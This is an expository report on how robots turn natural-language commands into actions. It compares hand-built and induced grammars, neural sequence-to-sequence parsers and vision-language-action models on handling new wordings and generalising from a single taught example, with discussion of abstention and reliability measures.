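# Lexical flexibility and one-shot generalisation in robot instruction following: grammars, neural models and hybrids

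## From an instruction to a robot's action

Robot instruction following is the task of turning a sentence in ordinary language into a robot's action. Told to "put the mug in the sink", the robot should find the mug, grasp it, carry it to the sink and let go. People word the same request in many ways, so a useful robot needs lexical flexibility, the ability to cope with new wordings. People also have chores and routines that no manufacturer foresees, and they would like to explain each one only once. Getting full use out of that single explanation is called one-shot generalisation. In 2020 three researchers at Stanford University argued that existing systems had one of these properties or the other. The test bed they built shows most of the components involved and is small enough to describe on a page.

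### A kitchen with six actions

In *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition*, Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang (2020) had paid crowdworkers control a simulated household robot. The simulation tracks objects, their attributes (such as whether the robot can pick them up or whether the faucet is on) and their relations, but it does not model three-dimensional space. The robot has six primitive actions, which it can perform without being taught. OBJ stands for any object.

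| Primitive action | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| GOTO OBJ | go to OBJ |
| PICKUP OBJ | pick up OBJ |
| OPEN OBJ | open OBJ |
| CLOSE OBJ | close OBJ |
| TOGGLE OBJ | turn on/off OBJ |
| PUT OBJ OBJ | put object OBJ |

The system starts with 44 example sentences, most of them small variations on these wordings, so at first it can't carry out a request like "wash the coffee mug". It has no primitive for washing, and it returns NOT-SURE, which prints an apology without moving the robot. Answering "not sure" instead of acting is called abstention.

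The user then explains the chore step by step. "Go to the mug and pick it up" becomes GOTO Mug; PICKUP Mug. The user continues with "Go to the sink and put it inside" and further instructions until the faucet is running. The simulation doesn't allow resets, so a user who triggers a wrong action has to correct it with more instructions.

When the task is over, the system shows the user each sentence that produced a NOT-SURE and asks which sequence of later actions carried it out. The user marks the sequence, and the system stores it with the sentence. For example, it pairs "wash the coffee mug" with a sequence that begins GOTO Mug; PICKUP Mug and ends TOGGLE Faucet. Each pair is a definition, with the new utterance as its head and the known steps as its body.

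After this lesson, the user will expect "wash the tomato" to work, although nobody has mentioned tomatoes. They will probably expect "clean the mug" to work too, although they said "wash" in the lesson.

### Programs and semantic parsers

`GOTO Mug; PICKUP Mug` is a very simple program. It is a sequence of primitive actions with their arguments, and it has no loops or conditions. A semantic parser is a system that turns a sentence into a program a machine can run.

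The general scheme comes from *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016). Given an utterance x in a context c, the system must produce an action y. For a robot, x is the command, c is the robot's surroundings and y is the sequence of things it should do. A semantic parser translates x into an intermediate expression z that captures its meaning, and a separate component, the executor, runs z to produce y. In Liang's example, the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" becomes max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), which the executor evaluates to 7.

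Working out what a sentence asks for is separate from carrying it out, so the parser can be right even when the action fails. PICKUP Mug is the correct reading of "pick up the mug" even if the action fails in the simulator because the robot's hand is full. The separation also gives people an interpretation they can read. During teaching, the kitchen system translates each action back into plain English for its users.

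A physical robot needs much more below the program. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, distinguish three levels using the example of a cup that belongs in a closed cabinet. Deciding to open the cabinet first is task planning, finding a path for the arm is motion planning, and regulating the grip is control. The simulated kitchen has only task planning. It has no arm to steer, so every error lies in how the words are interpreted or which steps are chosen. The simulation therefore suits the study of language much better than the study of robots.

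### Three routes from words to movement

A grammar builds the program with rules that each replace a stretch of the sentence with a piece of program. The parser keeps applying rules until a single piece covers the whole sentence. In Liang's question, one rule turns "prime" into the set of primes, another turns "less than 10" into the interval (−∞, 10), another intersects the two, and another turns "largest" into an instruction to take the maximum. A kitchen grammar would work the same way. One rule would turn "mug" into Mug, and another would turn "pick up" followed by any object into PICKUP with that object, giving PICKUP Mug. Engineers wrote the early grammars by hand. SHRDLU, a famous early system that moved blocks around a toy world in response to English commands, handled quite intricate sentences this way, but Liang notes that handwritten rules became increasingly hard to extend beyond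 such narrow domains.

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that reads the sentence and writes the program one token at a time, a token being a word or symbol. Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention*, built a semantic parser on this plan. Its first half, the encoder, turns the sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Its second half, the decoder, uses them to give every possible next token a probability, in view of the tokens already written. For a sentence q and a program a with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, this comes to

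p(a | q) = p(y₁ | q) × p(y₂ | y₁, q) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, q) × …

After writing GOTO, a decoder for kitchen instructions would compare the probabilities of Mug, Sink and every other token in its vocabulary, write the most likely one, and repeat until the most likely token is the end marker. It needs no hand-written rules. On a standard set of questions about job listings, Dong and Lapata's basic model got 87.1% right without hand-engineered features, while the best earlier system in their comparison got 90.7%.

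A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements without an intermediate program. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, define a VLA as a model that generates control commands directly, which excludes models that only choose among ready-made skills. By that definition, the kitchen robot would not be a VLA even with a camera. RT-2, an influential VLA from Google, outputs movements as text tokens. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives an example in which the output for one movement might be "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". Other VLAs produce continuous values instead of tokens. One of them, π0, generates its actions in short chunks, at up to 50 actions a second.

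Nothing in a string like that corresponds to "wash" or "mug". Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026) point out in *CoBoVLA* that when a VLA fails, it is hard to tell whether the model misinterpreted the instruction or interpreted it correctly but got the movement wrong. With a semantic parser, one can check the interpretation by reading the program.

### Training, fine-tuning and examples in the input

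All of these systems except a purely hand-written grammar get their behaviour from training, a procedure that adjusts numbers inside the system until its outputs fit a set of examples. For example, if Liang's grammar also contained a bad rule that maps "largest" to the minimum, the question about primes would have two candidate programs, one that evaluates to 7 and one that evaluates to 2. Each rule has a weight, and a program's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it uses. A program's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of both scores. When all weights are zero, each program has a probability of 50%. Training on the correct answer, 7, raises the good rule's weight and lowers the bad rule's weight. When these weights are +1 and −1, the right program has probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹), or about 0.88.

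A neural network has millions or billions of weights, and no single weight stands for a rule. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a large language model gets its weights. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in enormous collections of text, and after each batch the training procedure shifts all the weights slightly to make the true next word more probable. Fine-tuning then continues the same kind of training on new data from a particular domain.

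VLAs usually follow this order too. RT-2 began as a model pretrained on images and text from the internet, and was then fine-tuned on a mixture of web tasks and robot recordings. The recordings came from its predecessor, RT-1, whose training set held 130,000 episodes across 700 tasks. By comparison, a user's single explanation of how to wash a mug is very little data.

Pretraining affects how a model handles wording because it shapes how words are represented. A word embedding is a vector that represents a word, based on the words that appear near it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with counts from Wikipedia. "Pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and near "strawberry" 60 times, while "computer" rarely appears near either. "Computer" appears near "digital" 1,670 times and near "information" 3,325 times, while "pie" rarely does. If each word's counts are treated as a point in space,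 the fruits lie close together and far from the computing words. Modern systems learn shorter vectors than these on the same principle.

"Wash" and "clean" appear in similar contexts in English, so a network that receives them as embeddings starts with some evidence that they refer to the same action. This evidence can mislead, because "open" and "close" also appear in similar contexts but are opposite actions.

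Large language models added another way to use an example, called in-context learning. The user places the example in the model's input, next to the new request, and the model continues the text accordingly, with no change to its weights. For the kitchen, the input might list the six primitives, then give "wash the coffee mug" with its program, and end with "wash the tomato" and a blank for the program.

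*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, made the practice of including demonstrations in a model's input famous. Its term "one-shot" can mislead here, because it means only that the input contained one demonstration, whether or not the model then performed the task correctly. Jurafsky and Martin note that demonstrations seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the output, and that even demonstrations with wrong answers can improve performance. This is awkward for a robot that is shown a user's seven-step way of washing a mug, because it must learn those steps and their order from the example.

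### The trade-off claim

Karamcheti and colleagues described the trade-off in a paper presented at a workshop on interactive semantic parsing in November 2020. They write that grammar-based parsers "allow reliable one-shot generalization but lack lexical flexibility". A grammar that can handle "wash the coffee mug" may not handle "clean the mug". Neural sequence-to-sequence models, such as Dong and Lapata's, excel at lexical flexibility but "lack the ability to perform reliable one-shot generalization", because it is difficult to train them to generalise from individual examples. Karamcheti and colleagues responded with a neural parser that looks up the most similar taught example.

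The claim was more a premise of their project than a result, and their support for the neural half is thin. They cite a 2017 paper on machine translation by Koehn and Knowles and argue, reasonably, that one user's handful of new examples is too few for models that need a great deal of data. They also report, as an anecdotal observation, that a sequence-to-sequence model trained only on the kitchen's starting sentences answered "wash the coffee mug" with OPEN Mug, a program that does not execute. This shows that the model failed to abstain, but it does not show whether the same model, after one lesson in washing mugs, would have been able to wash a tomato.

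The neural parsers in question also predate the neural systems that robotics has since adopted. Dong and Lapata's parser started from random weights and learned from between 500 and 77,495 sentence-program pairs, depending on the dataset. In *Foundation Models in Robotics*, Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) describe 2018 to 2021 as a period when ready-made language models played a supporting role inside hand-engineered pipelines, and they place the arrival of VLAs in 2022 and 2023. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls VLA research "a central paradigm in embodied AI".

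Large language models took over much of the semantic parser's work. On a robot, they typically output plans, programs and calls to software tools, according to Hu and colleagues. The distinction between the two families is already becoming less clear. In one 2026 evaluation that Hu and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no robot-specific fine-tuning, chose target positions for a robot's hand, and a conventional layer handled the motion. The model did best on simulated tasks that depended on meaning and worst on those that needed precise or fast movement.

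These are now the usual neural systems for robot instruction following, so the 2020 claim needs testing again on them. There are reasons to expect a different result for both halves of the claim. A large language model has been trained on countless sentences containing "wash" and "clean" before it controls a robot, and it can use a new definition without any change to its weights. This might remove the weakness that Karamcheti and colleagues saw in neural models. A VLA, however, has no program in which to store a lesson, so teaching it to wash a mug usually means recording the movements and fine-tuning it on them.

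VLAs may not have the strength that the claim attributes to neural models. Arora and colleagues note that VLAs reach high success rates on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, but remain sensitive to paraphrasing.

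## Lexical flexibility and one-shot generalisation defined

Suppose a user has taught the kitchen robot one pair, an utterance u and a program p (shortened here):

u = "wash the mug"

p = GOTO Mug; PICKUP Mug; GOTO Sink; PUT Mug Sink; TOGGLE Faucet

A later request can differ from u in its argument, which is the object it concerns, in its wording, or in both.

| | Same argument | New argument |
|---|---|---|
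| Taught wording | "wash the mug" | "wash the tomato" |
| New wording | "clean the mug" | "clean the plate" |

Suppose a system has been taught a single pair, the command "wash the mug" and its action. Responding correctly to the same command again requires only memory. The system has one-shot generalisation if, after that single pair, it also gives the right action when the wording stays the same and the argument changes, as in "wash the tomato". It has lexical flexibility if it gives the right action for untaught wordings with the same argument, as in "clean the mug". "Clean the plate" requires both abilities because the wording and the argument both change.

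The argument is the object itself, so if the user says "wash the cup" and means the same mug, only the wording has changed. Lexical flexibility also doesn't depend on a lesson. One can test it on a primitive action, by saying "grab the mug" instead of "pick up the mug", or on a VLA, by rewording the instructions it was trained on.

A system can handle each change separately and still fail when both occur together. It might get "clean the mug" right only because that sentence shares a noun with the lesson, whereas "clean the plate" shares only "the". Karamcheti and colleagues treat the combined case as a harder kind of generalisation and write that they "cannot guarantee learning this in a single step".

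Other definitions combine the two changes. In *Look-up and Adapt*, Lu, Arabshahi and colleagues (2019) define a domain as all the utterance-program pairs that a set of grammar rules can generate. They define one-shot semantic parsing as a task in which a system has pairs from an old domain, receives one pair from a new domain, and must parse the new domain's other utterances. Their sample domain contains both "parents of John" and "John's parents", which have the same program. The task therefore tests new arguments and new wordings together, so a low score doesn't show which caused the errors.

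### Neighbouring ideas

"Wash the tomato" is also a case of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known words and structures. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) call this particular kind systematicity. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Their test keeps certain combinations of words out of the training data but lets each word appear in any number of others. A parser that had seen "wash" with 500 objects would pass if it could handle a new one, whereas one-shot generalisation requires it to do this after seeing "wash" with only one object.

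Hupkes and colleagues also test substitutivity, which is close to lexical flexibility, by replacing a word with a synonym and checking whether the model's output stays the same. However, they invent the synonyms and put both words in the training data, so the model can learn that they match. When a user teaches "wash" and later says "clean", the lesson contains no evidence about "clean", so any link between the two words has to come from another source.

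Accuracy after a few examples is a different measure again, because it is an average and can hide large differences between wordings. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, report that π0.5, a successor to the VLA π0, turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when told "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told "switch on the hot plate", an average of 51%.

The most deceptive neighbour of lexical flexibility is insensitivity to language. A robot that turns on the stove whatever anyone says will survive every rewording of "turn on the stove". To tell the two apart, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, leave the scene and the success test alone and give the robot the instruction for another task. If it still completes the original task, it didn't need the instruction. They call the fraction of success that does depend on the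 instruction the language share:

language share = (success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct instruction

The VLA OpenVLA-OFT had a language share of 2% on a set of tasks where the scene reveals the target, and 100% on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. Its tolerance of rewording on the first set is therefore not evidence of lexical flexibility. The share is an upper bound, because a wrong but fluent instruction can also mislead the robot.

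*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes policies whose predicted actions shift when the instruction changes but that still fail to follow the new instruction, so reacting to words isn't sufficient either. Lexical flexibility requires a policy to keep the same action when only the wording changes and to switch to the correct action when the meaning changes.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) test both conditions from identical starting positions. The robot should perform the original task when its instruction is paraphrased, perform a different task when given that task's instruction, and stay still when the instruction names an absent object.

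### Reliability and abstention

That last requirement matters because, for some requests, none of the actions the robot has learned is right. A lesson covers a request if a person with ordinary knowledge of kitchens who had seen the lesson would use the taught steps to carry out the request. A system is reliable if it gives the right action for every request covered by a lesson it has learned and abstains on all others.

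*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention for robots as withholding execution, whether the robot admits uncertainty or asks the user for clarification. Most VLAs have no "not sure" output, so Jang and colleagues use movement to judge whether they abstain. They count an episode as a non-start if the arm moves less than 5 cm, touches nothing and completes no task. By this measure, none of the six policies they tested ever abstained when the instruction was empty.

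A system can therefore fail by acting wrongly or by refusing a request that it should cover. In an invented example of 100 requests, 80 are covered and 20 are not.

| Invented counts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, right action | 60 | 76 |
| Covered, wrong action | 0 | 4 |
| Covered, "not sure" | 20 | 0 |
| Not covered, "not sure" | 20 | 4 |
| Not covered, acted anyway | 0 | 16 |
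| **Correct responses** | **80** | **80** |
| **Wrong actions** | **0** | **20** |

Both systems are 80% accurate over 100 instructions. System A's 20 errors each require the user to explain something, while system B's 20 errors are unwanted actions, some of which may break something. Most people would therefore prefer A in a kitchen with fragile dishes.

A and B differ on two standard measures. Coverage is the share of requests the system acts on, and risk is the share of those actions that are wrong. A has 60% coverage and zero risk, while B has 96% coverage and a risk of 20/96, or about 21%.

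The same choice arises in real systems. In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) took 100 low-confidence programs that a neural parser had written for a digital assistant. Executing them all would have run 67 wrong programs. A confidence threshold cut this to 16 but also rejected about half of the 33 correct programs. Asking users to confirm a plain-English version of each program gave a better balance between avoiding wrong programs and keeping correct ones. When the system parsed the confirmed sentence afresh, it acted on 68 requests and got 28 of them wrong.

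A high abstention rate proves little unless the test also includes requests that the robot should carry out. Yeke and colleagues gave vision-language models acting as robot planners 6,069 instructions, all of which called for abstention. The best model abstained on 39.0% of them. On a subset of the instructions, one planner reached 93.6% after the researchers added a written abstention policy and some examples to its input. That is a large improvement, but a planner that abstained on every instruction would score 100%.

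The opposite gap is more common. A plain success rate counts refusals and wrong actions alike as failures. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) tests a VLA on instructions in Greek, and in 82% of the failures the robot completed a different task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define "reliability" more broadly than this report does. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and count tolerance of rewording as part of robustness. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, compute (2s − 1)², where s is the task's success rate, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 0 if it succeeds on half of its runs, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. They give consistent failure full marks because they want reliability to be independent of capability, and a user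 can at least plan around a robot that always fails to wash plates. But a robot that fails a taught command every time has not learned it, so the definition used here also requires the action to be right.

No finite test can show that a system succeeds on every covered request. If it handles 30 randomly chosen requests without an error, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence).

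### Hard cases

Karamcheti and colleagues give an example in which they expect a system like theirs to fail completely. A user teaches the robot to wash a spoon and then asks it to wash the table. The system would substitute the new object into the taught program and try to run GOTO Table; PICKUP Table; GOTO Sink; PUT Table Sink; TOGGLE Faucet.

The grid describes how a request differs from the lesson, but deciding whether the lesson covers the request takes a separate judgement. "Wash the table" and "wash the tomato" have the same place on the grid, because both keep the lesson's wording and change the argument. Yet the spoon lesson doesn't cover "wash the table", since nobody who had watched it would carry the table to the sink. Unless the robot has also learned to wipe surfaces, the reliable response is "not sure".

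A narrower slot helps somewhat. If the slot in "wash the OBJ" accepts only objects that the robot can pick up, it excludes the table but still accepts a toaster.

Linguists call applying a rule too widely overgeneralisation. Children who have learned the regular English past tense sometimes say "goed" and "breaked", and Hupkes and colleagues use such errors as evidence that a learner has acquired a rule. The error with the table is similar, because only a system that had generalised from the spoon could make it.

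On the other side of the grid, near-synonyms are hard to classify, because whether two sentences are rewordings of each other depends on the programs available as well as on what the words mean. In the simulated kitchen, "rinse the mug" is probably a rewording of "wash the mug", because the robot can only put the mug in the sink and turn on the faucet. For a robot that can use soap, they are different tasks.

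Li and colleagues had one language model write paraphrases meant to preserve the task and a second model check them. One of the researchers then reviewed 240 of the approved paraphrases and judged that 78 of them changed the task. Removing these didn't materially alter the measured drop in performance from rewording, but a test set in which a third of the paraphrases are doubtful can make a system look less flexible than it is.

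Users have difficulty too. In another experiment by Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, people chose among plain-English versions of several candidate programs. They corrected five of the parser's errors but turned four correct programs into wrong ones, often because the options looked like paraphrases but stood for subtly different programs.

Some words have meanings specific to one user. *Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018) describes a robot interface called Flipper, in which a user can define "throw item" as "drop item". Flipper then adds a rule that makes "throw" equivalent to "drop". Dropping the item is the right action when this user says "throw", but it may not be when a visitor does.

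The right action is therefore the one the speaker intends, and a word's usual meaning is only evidence of that intention. Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, where 70 people taught one shared system, Voxelurn, to build structures from coloured blocks. Voxelurn ranks interpretations partly by who wrote a rule and who is speaking. Its designers also stopped users from redefining the core language, because otherwise "red" could come to mean many different colours.

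### What one example leaves open

Voxelurn also shows that a single example can fit more than one rule. Suppose a user defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". One rule that fits this definition covers adding a block of any colour in any direction any number of times. Another covers repeating any action, so it would also handle "move left times 3".

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, use this uncertainty to decide when to abstain. Their system considers every mapping from words to meanings that fits the training examples. It answers only if all of them agree on the new input, and otherwise returns "don't know". From "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio", because area of Ohio = cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa + area of Iowa. On a standard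 set of geography questions, every answer it gave was correct, but it produced full programs for only 59% of them. The best ordinary parser at the time had 91.1% precision and recall.

The guarantee holds only if the true mapping is among those the system considers. In the kitchen example, suppose the system considers only mappings in which "wash" has one program template for all objects. The spoon lesson then determines the template, so all the remaining mappings give the same program for the tomato. They also give the same program for the table, but it is wrong. If the system instead allows a different template for each object, the remaining mappings differ on both the tomato and the table, and the system must abstain on everything except the spoon. The lesson is the same in both cases, so the difference in generalisation comes entirely from the assumption about which objects are alike.

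Assumptions about speakers can also help. In *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (2016), Wang, Liang and Manning describe a block game in which the computer starts with no knowledge of the player's language. After learning "remove red", it tended to interpret "remove cyan" as removing the red blocks, because it had linked the word "remove" to that action. In their worked example, removing red has a probability of 0.6 and removing cyan 0.2. The researchers then had the computer assume that a player who wanted the red blocks gone would have said "remove red" again. This lowered the probability of removing red to 0.24 and raised that of removing cyan to 0.38, the same as for the other actions the player had not yet named.

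This assumption conflicts with lexical flexibility. If a new word suggests a new meaning, "clean the mug" should mean something other than "wash the mug". Wang, Liang and Manning acknowledge that their model of the speaker is wrong for people who use synonyms. To interpret both "remove cyan" and "clean the mug" correctly, a system needs to know that cyan and red are different colours and that cleaning and washing are often the same chore. It can't learn either fact from one lesson in washing a mug.

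## Grammar rules: why one definition generalises and a synonym fails

Whether a lesson in washing a mug carries over to a tomato depends on which parts of the lesson the system treats as replaceable. A grammar marks those parts with slots. A slot is a gap in a rule that any phrase of the right type can fill. A rule for washing needs only one:

wash OBJ → GOTO OBJ; PICKUP OBJ; GOTO Sink; PUT OBJ Sink; TOGGLE Faucet

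The left side of the rule is a pattern for the sentence, and the right side is a template for the program. "Wash" is a fixed word, so the rule applies only to sentences with that exact word in that position. OBJ is a slot of the type "object". When the parser reads "wash the tomato", another rule turns "the tomato" into Tomato, which fits the slot because it is an object. The parser then writes Tomato wherever the template has OBJ. This works even if nobody has ever mentioned washing a tomato, provided the grammar lists "tomato" as an object.

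The system has to infer this rule from the user's one example about one mug, working out that the mug can change while the sink and the faucet stay the same. Researchers call this step rule induction. Voxelurn, the block-building system that Wang and colleagues presented in 2017, is useful for studying it because users taught the system thousands of definitions.

### From one definition to a rule

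Voxelurn starts with a programming language of fewer than 100 rules. The command "add red top" puts a red block on top of the selected position, and "repeat 3 [add red top]" does so three times. Like the kitchen grammar, the language has types. Red is a colour (C), top is a direction (D), 3 is a number (N), and a complete command such as "add red top" is an action (A).

If a user types something that Voxelurn can't parse, or rejects every interpretation it offers, the system prompts the user for a definition. For example, a user might define "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". Unlike a programmer defining a function, the user writes ordinary values and doesn't have to declare which ones are arguments.

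Voxelurn can parse the whole body of the definition, because the user had to write it in language the system already understood, but it can parse only pieces of the head, because no rule covers "times". It then looks for pieces of the head whose programs also occur in the body.

| Piece of the head | Type | Also in the body? |
|---|---|---|
| red | colour | yes |
| top | direction | yes |
| 3 | number | yes |
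| add red top | action | yes |
| times | none | no |

The matching pieces are candidates for slots. Some overlap, as "add red top" does with "red" and "top". The system can't replace the same word twice, so it has to choose a set of matches that don't overlap. It then replaces each match with its type, in both the sentence and the program. This definition allows two such sets, and each gives a rule.

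| Matches replaced | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| red, top, 3 | add C D times N → repeat N [add C D] |
| add red top, 3 | A times N → repeat N [A] |

Voxelurn has 10 colours, 6 directions and the numbers 1 to 10, so the rule "add C D times N" covers 10 × 6 × 10 = 600 commands, of which the user taught one. The rule "A times N", where A is any action, covers the same 600 and the repetition of every other action. Its result is also an action, so the rule can apply twice, as in "add red top times 3 times 2".

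A definition is more informative than the training pairs that earlier induction methods used. Those methods started from a sentence and its finished program and proposed rules linking almost any part of one to almost any part of the other. Most of these rules were spurious. Voxelurn has already parsed the definition's body, and the parse shows which phrase produced which part of the program, so it considers only those parts. It may miss some good rules, but every bad rule adds to the list of interpretations that users have to look through.

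### Which parts to replace

An obvious shortcut would be to replace the largest match, but it can go wrong. Suppose a user wants a red block on the left and another at the current position, and defines "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red". The largest match is "add red left". Replacing it gives this rule:

A and here → A; add red

Someone who now types "add blue left and here" gets a blue block on the left and a red one at the current position. The rule has kept a red block from the lesson as if the colour were essential. Replacing only "red" and "left" gives the correct rule:

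add C D and here → add C D; add C

C now appears twice in the program, so both blocks change colour together.

Choosing the match that accounts for most of the body also fails. That match is "add red", which appears twice in the body. Replacing it gives a rule for "A left and here", which keeps "left" as a fixed word and accepts actions that make no sense when followed by a direction.

Voxelurn makes one rule from a definition by replacing only colours, numbers and directions. It makes another from the set of matches with the highest total score under its current weights. It learns these weights from the results users accept, so the weight of a rule that keeps producing unwanted results should fall. As the weights change, the same definition can produce a different rule.

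### How reliable the taught language was

Wang and colleagues recruited their users on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Seventy workers passed a test that required copying a structure exactly, and 42 of them then built whatever they liked. Over three days they built 230 structures, including monsters, bridges and a deer. They wrote 2,495 definitions, whose bodies averaged 6.5 sentences, and the system induced 2,817 rules from them.

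The users preferred the language they had taught the system. They used it instead of the original programming language in 85.9% of the last 10,000 utterances for which they accepted a result.

This figure shows that people will teach a system and then use what they have taught, but it isn't a measure of one-shot generalisation. It includes "l", a short form of "select left", and "dancer", which builds one particular structure and has no slots. Reusing either requires only memory. Most of the definitions for complex objects were of this kind. However, the two induced rules with the highest weights correspond to "add row red right 5" and "select left 2", both of which contain values that can vary. Some of the reuse evidently involved slots, but the study has no separate success rate for taught commands with new arguments.

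Its other numbers are evidence against calling the system reliable. An utterance had one interpretation in the original language but an average of 8.73 over the whole experiment, and users picked the result they meant. They tried 64,075 utterances and accepted a result for 36,589 of them, or 57%. Some of the rest must have been experiments or changes of mind. Even so, giving a person a list to choose from is easier than acting correctly without help.

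Some definitions also generalised wrongly. One user taught "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here" with a body that contained neither a 3 nor a 9. The induction procedure could not match these numbers to anything in the body, so both stayed in the rule as fixed words, and the rule would not match a request for a tower 4 tall. In "black 10x10x10 frame", the system read "10x10x10" as a single word and couldn't find the numbers in it.

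*Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Interaction* (Wang, 2017), the dissertation that includes this work, reports that the same definitions generalised differently, and usually worse, when they arrived in a different order. Even small timing differences between parts of the software could do harm, so the researchers had to replay the definitions in exactly the original order. After thousands of rules had accumulated, Wang found it difficult to predict what the system would do with a particular sentence.

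The 2020 claim that grammars generalise reliably from one example therefore holds for a single rule but overstates the reliability of a system that induces rules. Once "add C D times N" is in the grammar, it supplies the right program for all 600 commands. Problems arise when the system has to decide which rule to induce, and when thousands of rules from dozens of people compete. Both problems should be much smaller for a household robot with one user, a few definitions and slots only for objects. But the robot would lose Voxelurn's safeguard against misinterpretation, because it can't show its user nine finished chores and ask which one they wanted.

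### A spoken lesson on a real robot

Scheutz, Krause and colleagues (2017) used a similar method to teach physical robots in *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*. In one demonstration, a person says they will teach the robot how to do a squat. They tell it to raise its hands, crouch, stand up and lower its hands, then finish with "That is how you do a squat." The robot stores the four steps as a script with a slot for whoever performs it. A script for emptying a box would also have a slot for the object.

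A spoken lesson poses a problem that a typed one doesn't, because the robot may never have heard the new word. In another demonstration, a person says "Pick up the knife by the handle" to a robot that doesn't know "handle". The speech recogniser stores the sound under a temporary label, and the parser guesses that the new word is a noun because "the" needs a noun after it. The robot asks what a handle is, playing back the person's own voice for the word it can't pronounce. The person explains that it is the orange part of the knife, and the robot picks the knife up by that part.

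The two demonstrations had a success rate of nearly 100% when people repeated the taught command. That is a good result for a physical robot, but repeating a command tests memory and motor control more than generalisation. Scheutz and colleagues argue that testing a random sample of definitions would make no sense, just as it makes no sense to check a correct multiplication program on a few numbers. This argument is fair for slot filling, which is mechanical, but much weaker for the question of which cases a lesson covers. They acknowledge that the sentence about the orange part doesn't hold for all handles, and correct slot filling doesn't determine what a robot should do with a knife that has a black handle.

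The robots also depend on a fixed set of sentence forms. A lesson has to begin with a phrase such as "I will teach you how to" or "I will explain how to". "Pick up" and "grab" both work as commands only because the designers listed both.

### Why "clean the mug" fails

Suppose the kitchen robot has the washing rule and a user says "clean the mug". The parser turns "the mug" into Mug, as before, and looks for a rule that fits the rest of the sentence. The washing rule requires "wash", so it doesn't apply. If no other rule applies either, the parser can't build a single piece that covers the whole sentence, and the system returns NOT-SURE. The parser checks only whether two words are identical, so it treats "clean" as no closer to "wash" than "drop" is.

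The same check lets the grammar accept new commands and reject wrong matches. "Wash the tomato" works because the fixed word is identical and the tomato has the right type. "Drop the mug" doesn't start the faucet, because "drop" isn't "wash". When the grammar misses a synonym, the robot therefore doesn't act, and the user has to give an explanation that a person wouldn't have needed.

This becomes tiresome if it happens often, and there are many ways to word the same command. Wang counts 32 variants of "red cube size 5", made by reordering the parts, leaving some out, or saying "color red" instead of "red". Voxelurn's induction procedure treats them all as different. Wang had hoped that a large enough group of users would eventually teach the system every reasonable wording, but after it had learned from more than 60,000 commands, it was still easy to think of sentences it couldn't handle.

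### Teaching synonyms one at a time

The simplest remedy is for the user to teach the robot the synonym. If the user defines "clean the mug" as "wash the mug", the induction procedure finds "the mug" in both sentences and replaces it with a slot. The resulting rule covers "clean OBJ", so "clean the plate" will also work, and each synonym needs only one definition, however many objects there are.

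Voxelurn's users did this constantly. For "select left" alone they introduced "left", "l", "go left", "mov left", "sel left" and "<". Such definitions create ambiguity, particularly when the new form is very short. One user defined many concepts as single short words, and training gave that user's rules the most negative weight of all the system's features, so the system learned to avoid them.

In some cases a new word has to become interchangeable with an old one before a definition can generalise. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who defines "move up" as "move top". Voxelurn has no parse for "up", so it finds no match and learns a rule only for that exact phrase. It therefore also compares the two sentences word by word. "Move" occurs in both, which leaves one unmatched word on each side, so Voxelurn pairs them and treats "up" as meaning the direction top.

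It does this very cautiously. The body must be a single sentence, and all but one or two words in each sentence must align with words in the other. A definition with several steps, such as the one for "add green monster", usually introduces a new concept whose words have no counterparts in the body. These limits keep out bad rules, but they also restrict the method to near-copies of a sentence the system knows, so it would not help with "give the mug a wash".

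A robot can also learn synonyms without asking anyone for a definition. In *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Commands through Human-Robot Dialog*, Thomason, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built an agent for a robot that could walk to rooms and deliver items in an office building. The agent started with 105 dictionary entries, 40 of them names, and five training sentences paired with their meanings. One user told it, "please report to room 3418". It had no entry for "report", so it asked the user to reword the request. The user said "go to room 3418", which it could interpret. The agent then searched for an entry for "report" that would give the first sentence the same meaning as the second. The entry it found has the meaning of "go" and a slot for the destination, so "report" should then work for every other room.

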